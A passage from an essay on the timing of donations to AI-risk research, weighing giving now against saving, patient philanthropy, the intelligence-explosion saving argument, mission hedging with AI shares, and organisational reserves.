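The depression figure depends heavily on the assumed chance that the organisation and its work survive. If that chance is 10% instead of 50%, the gift is worth 1.2 in that scenario, and the overall expected value drops to 1.40. The multipliers also apply to research. A gift that trains grantmakers for the expected surge in funding would be worth most if the boom continued and could be nearly useless in a depression.

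The calculation also assumes that the organisation still has the money when the downturn begins. If it has already spent the gift on research, a later shortage of donors or fall in salaries can't make that research cheaper. The downturn can then change the research's value only by allowing more time for it to be useful or by affecting whether the work survives. Suppose the finished research is worth 1.1 after a fall in AI shares, 1 in a recession, 1.5 in a depression and 0.01 after a breakdown. Its expected value is about 1.04, so nearly all of the gain in the table comes from having money left to spend in a downturn. Before giving, a donor can ask how many months the organisation could continue if its largest funder stopped paying, and what it would cut first.

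## Whether to give now or later

A donor who wants money to be available in a downturn can also keep it, for example by investing $100,000 and deciding every year whether to give it. The money would probably grow, and the donor would learn more about which research is useful. But the chance to reduce the risk might pass before they give, and the gift would be worth nothing if it arrived after a catastrophe.

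### The simplest rule

In *Giving now vs. later for existential risk*, Dickens (2020) starts with a donor who must spend a whole budget either now or later. Dickens assumes that nobody else pays to reduce the risk, that any reduction is permanent, and that each halving of the risk costs twice as much as the one before.

Let *p* be the yearly probability of extinction and *x* the budget, as a multiple of the sum that would halve this risk. Spending *x* lowers the yearly risk from *p* to *p* ÷ (1 + *x*). At a constant yearly risk of *p*, humanity lasts 1 ÷ *p* years on average, so spending *x* extends this to (1 + *x*) ÷ *p* years, a gain of *x* ÷ *p* years.

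If the donor waits a year, the budget grows to (1 + *r*) × *x*, but the chance that anyone is left to use it is only 1 − *p*. Waiting therefore multiplies the value of the gift by

**(1 − p) × (1 + r)**

Giving now is better if this quantity is below 1. When the interest rate and the yearly probability of extinction are both small, that happens if the probability of extinction exceeds the interest rate. The size of the budget makes no difference.

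| Yearly risk | Return | Value after waiting one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23% | 5% | 1.05 | 1.59 |
| 5% | 2% | 0.97 | 0.73 |

The first risk is the average of the published estimates Dickens had collected. The highest estimate was 0.71% a year, so even the forecaster who made it should have waited if investments returned more than that after inflation. The second risk adds up to about 40% over ten years, which some people who work on AI would consider realistic.

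For AI risk, *p* should include every way the money could come too late, including transformative AI having already arrived and turned out well. If the chances of these add up to 10% a year, waiting is better only if the return is above 11%. The return should also be net of rising research costs. If investments earn 7% while the cost of a researcher-year rises by 6%, the donor can buy less than 1% more research after a year.

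### Other donors, growth and temporary reductions

Dickens then assumes that other people will spend money on the problem a century from now. The table shows the return above which waiting is better, for a yearly risk of 0.2% and a budget of $1 billion.

| Others' spending in a century | If halving the risk costs $10 million | If it costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| $10 billion | 1.2% | 0.22% |
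| $100 billion | 3.2% | 0.35% |
| $1 trillion | 5.5% | 1.2% |

Other donors' money will make the world safer later, which makes it more valuable to survive until then. A donation now raises the chance of doing so, which is a reason to give now.

A gift may also attract new people and donors to the field. This matters for timing mainly if the resulting growth lasts longer for early gifts than for late ones, as it probably will with AI. If transformative AI arrives in ten years, a gift today has ten years to attract people, and a gift made eight years from now has two. If the growth never stops, giving early is better whenever the field grows faster than investments. Results from Dickens's program suggested that growth of just 1% a year usually favours giving now, although he didn't entirely trust them.

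If spending reduces the risk only temporarily, donors should spread it out, because the first dollars in each period do the most good. *Optimal Allocation of Spending on Existential Risk Reduction* models the extreme case, in which spending lowers the risk only while it lasts. The best plan in that model is to save everything until the fund reaches a certain size and then spend at a rising rate. According to the paper, its simplifications probably make waiting look better than it is.

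Models that include AI timelines give different ideal spending rates. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a later model by Dickens, the best rate never exceeds 5% of donors' capital a year, even if AI arrives soon. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) recommended at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%. They believed the field was spending at most 3% at the time. Their best schedule was usually 5% to 15% better than spending just the interest, which is a small gain compared with the differences between research projects.

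These rates apply to all donors combined. This year's estimated $1.85 billion would be 5% of $37 billion, but nobody knows how much wealth donors intend for AI safety. If the field is spending too slowly, a small donor should give everything now instead of 5% a year, because one small budget won't use up the best opportunities.

### Patient philanthropy

The economist Philip Trammell has made the best-known case for waiting, possibly for centuries, before giving. In an interview by Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’...*, he observed that US shares had returned over 7% a year for a century. At that rate, money doubles about every ten years and grows roughly a thousandfold in a hundred. He also argued that later donors will know more. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have chosen to give out mosquito nets against malaria, because nobody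 knew about germs. Finally, he argued that now is unlikely to be the most important time to spend money, because history is long.

Trammell used land to illustrate the advantage of patience. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as buying the land, so someone willing to wait a century can buy all later use of it for the remaining 10%.

Patience also affects displacement. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, points out that if a patient donor pays for a project today, impatient donors may spend less on it. It can be better for the patient donor to let them pay first and save for the years after their money has run out. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, found that patient funders in this situation invest everything for a long time before they spend anything.

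War could destroy a fund meant to last for centuries, or trustees with other aims could redirect it. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, adds that poor people who receive cash today could invest it themselves. If they would rather spend it, a donor who waits on their behalf is overruling them. The same argument applies to a research organisation, which can save a gift for later. If its managers would rather hire someone now, they presumably think the work is urgent, though they may also hire because managers like larger teams.

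People who expect transformative AI within years see little time for investments to grow. At 7%, $100,000 becomes $140,000 in five years. They also believe that the important moment Trammell would wait for has come, which by his reasoning means patient donors should be spending now. Dickens adds that the argument for waiting depends on other funders being impatient, whereas much of the money for existential risk comes from people who already care about the distant future. Patient philanthropy is therefore a weak reason to delay a gift to AI-risk research, except for someone who thinks advanced AI is many decades away.

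### Whether late money will buy automated research

A newer argument for waiting applies even if advanced AI arrives soon. William MacAskill and Tom Davidson's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2026) argues that donors should keep most of their money for the intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves AI. They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times by then. AI could also replace the researchers and managers who are now hard to hire, so later donations could fund far more work on pandemic defences, interpreting AI models or neglected areas of philosophy.

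Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026) reports that MacAskill's draft had large donors giving about 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. Manifund recommends 30% to 50%, mainly because other future donors already own AI shares. A donor with $1 billion might supply half of this year's funding. If AI shares rise tenfold, that donor has $10 billion, but the others may be giving $1 trillion a year, which would reduce the donor's share to 1%. Waiting is then better only if the whole pool does more than 50 times as much good in the later year.

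Cheaper research helps a late donor less than it might seem, because it is cheaper for everyone. If, as Hazem assumes, every doubling of total research removes the same share of the risk, the value of a gift depends on the percentage by which it increases the total. In an invented example, the field has done 100 units of research so far, and other donors will buy 10 units if the gift comes now or 100 if it comes later.

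| Timing of the gift | The gift buys | All other research | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 unit | 110 units | 0.91% |
| Later, without automation | 1 unit | 200 units | 0.50% |
| Later, when AI makes every dollar buy five times as much | 5 units | 600 units | 0.83% |

AI makes the late gift five times as productive but only 1.7 times as valuable, which doesn't quite make up for the extra money from other donors. If the gift has doubled in the stock market by then, the increase is 1.67%, and waiting is better if there is at least a 55% chance that the research still comes in time.

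The late donor does better by using AI for something other donors ignore, or by adopting it sooner than they do. MacAskill and Davidson expect such bargains while large institutions are slow to adapt. The late donor also does better if the expected wealth never reaches charities. Canelakes (2026) calls the pledges by Anthropic's founders "voluntary, revocable" in a headline. However, AI use is already expensive, and today's models are much better at routine research tasks than at inventing methods. MacAskill worries that giving well on a large scale may require years of practical experience that no amount of AI labour can replace.

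Part of the dispute is about what donations should achieve. A commenter on *Contra MacAskill* explained that MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, so he cares relatively more about improving those futures than about preventing extinction. Money for that purpose may still be useful during an intelligence explosion. A donor who mainly wants to prevent AI from escaping human control needs results before then. Manifund also objects that handing a foundation's billions to AI systems at that stage looks much like letting AI take over. Participants in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* disagreed about whether money would still be useful once very advanced AI exists.

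Waiting gives donors time to learn. One reader of *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, an essay for people who own shares in AI companies, illustrated this with invented numbers. The reader values $1 for a favourite project today as much as $1.70 for it in a year. But a better project might turn up by then, so $1.40 in a year that can go to any project is worth as much as $1.70 restricted to the old favourite. With these numbers, the donor should wait only if the money will grow by more than 40% in that year. Another reader put money in a donor-advised fund and regretted it after deciding that the best opportunities were groups the fund couldn't support.

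Other readers replied that people learn mostly from projects that somebody has funded. That is a good reason for the field as a whole to spend early, but a weaker one for a small donor, who can learn from other people's grants for free. However, Forethought also considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors. A donor with $10 billion may struggle to spend it well this year, whereas a donor with $10,000 needs only one good opportunity.

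### Mission hedging

A donor who waits has to decide what to own in the meantime. One option is mission hedging, which means holding assets that rise in value when money is most needed. In the usual example, a climate foundation buys shares in oil companies so that it has more to spend if the world burns more oil. A donor who thinks fast AI progress raises the risk might similarly buy shares in AI companies.

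Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and a donated dollar does 3 units of good if progress is fast and 1 if it is slow. An ordinary fund turns each dollar into $1.20 in both cases. AI shares turn it into $2.00 or $0.40, which is also $1.20 on average. The ordinary fund produces 2.4 units of good on average and the AI shares 3.2. (All of these numbers are invented.) In general,

**expected good = average return × average value of a dollar + covariance of the two**

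The covariance between an investment's return and the good done by a donated dollar is positive if the two tend to be high at the same time. Mission hedging is worthwhile if the gain from this covariance outweighs any loss of average return.

For AI safety, the covariance could easily be negative. Fast progress may leave too little time for new research, and it makes other donors with AI shares richer. If a dollar does only 0.5 units of good when progress is fast, the ordinary fund produces 0.9 units on average and the AI shares 0.7. In the earlier calculation of how a crash affects donations, a gift was worth 2.5 times as much after a fall in AI shares as in a continuing boom. A donor who believes those numbers should hold cash or bonds, so that they can still give after other donors have lost their wealth.

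AI shares may also follow AI progress only loosely. In *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, Dickens put the correlation at 0.3 at best for a simple portfolio. An index of semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI tests between 2008 and 2021, hardly better than the 0.15 for large US companies. Mission hedging usually did worse than an ordinary diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. The correlation is probably higher now that AI earns chipmakers so much, but his result also depends on how valuable a dollar is at different levels of AI progress, and he admits he largely made up those values.

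AI shares can fall while the risk stays high. Free models might destroy the leading companies' profits without making AI any less powerful, or a government might take the companies over. *Most donors get risk wrong* (2026) notes that semiconductor and AI hardware shares lost more than $1 trillion in July, although models improved quickly that year. In the first example above, mission hedging loses its whole advantage if AI shares fall to $0.40 in a third of the worlds with fast progress.

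Many people also object to owning the companies whose work they fear. Buying existing shares has a negligible effect on a company's finances, because the money goes to the previous owner and the sums are relatively small. For example, $100,000 is one part in 15 million of the $1.5 trillion valuation that Pollard reports for Anthropic's stock-market debut. Buying newly issued shares does fund the company, but another investor would often have bought them otherwise.

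The effect on the donor is harder to dismiss. Someone whose future giving depends on AI shares has a reason to want those companies to do well, and may be slower to criticise them or to fund groups that want to stop them.

### Reserves and early hiring

An organisation faces the same choice when it decides how much of a gift to hold in reserve against the loss of a funder.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group spends $1 million a year and could hold another $1 million in reserve. If it lost its main funder without a reserve, the team would break up, and the lost work and rebuilding would cost the equivalent of $3 million. Holding the reserve for a year delays $1 million of research, which costs the equivalent of $150,000 after interest. The reserve is worth holding if the yearly chance of losing the funder is above 5%, since 5% of $3 million is $150,000. A reserve of one year's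 spending therefore makes sense for a group with one or two large funders and staff who would be hard to replace. A group with many independent donors, or one that mostly hires contractors for short projects, can manage with less. Neither should keep its reserve in AI shares if its donors' wealth depends on them.

A gift to an organisation with ample reserves may in effect be a late gift. If the organisation has two years' spending in the bank and doesn't change its plans, the new money pays for work in the third year. The donor could have kept the money until then and decided later where to give it. The gift counts as early only if it leads the organisation to hire sooner or take on something it would otherwise have postponed.

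Hiring early can increase a team's later capacity because new staff eventually train others. If the capacity added by one supervisor grows by 25% a year, it reaches 2.4 times its original size after four years, while money invested at 7% a year reaches only 1.3 times. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* compares a donation that funds early hiring to a share in a fast-growing company. The comparison holds only while the team can find good candidates and somebody keeps paying them. When FTX collapsed, people lost their posts even though the field had been expected to grow.

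*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) explains why some work is more valuable early. Building up a field and setting its direction affect the work that follows, and research whose steps must be done in order needs an early start. Work on a specific danger can be better done later, when people understand the danger better. A donor might therefore fund a new research manager now, but wait to pay for tests of a model that doesn't exist yet.

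Political work can have fixed deadlines. *We need unhobbled donors*, written before the November midterms, argued that a dollar in 2026 could buy things that a dollar in 2028 could not. It is now too late for a donation to affect the result of a candidate's 2026 campaign, however well the donor's investments do. Relationships with officials also take years to build, so a group that starts hiring after an AI accident may miss the months when legislators are willing to act.

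A donor who can't give yet, for instance because their shares are still locked up, can sometimes help with a firm promise. An organisation that trusts the promise can use its reserves to hire now and refill them when the money arrives. The promise should be for a fixed sum in dollars rather than a number of shares, because an organisation can't safely offer someone a two-year contract without knowing how much money it will receive.
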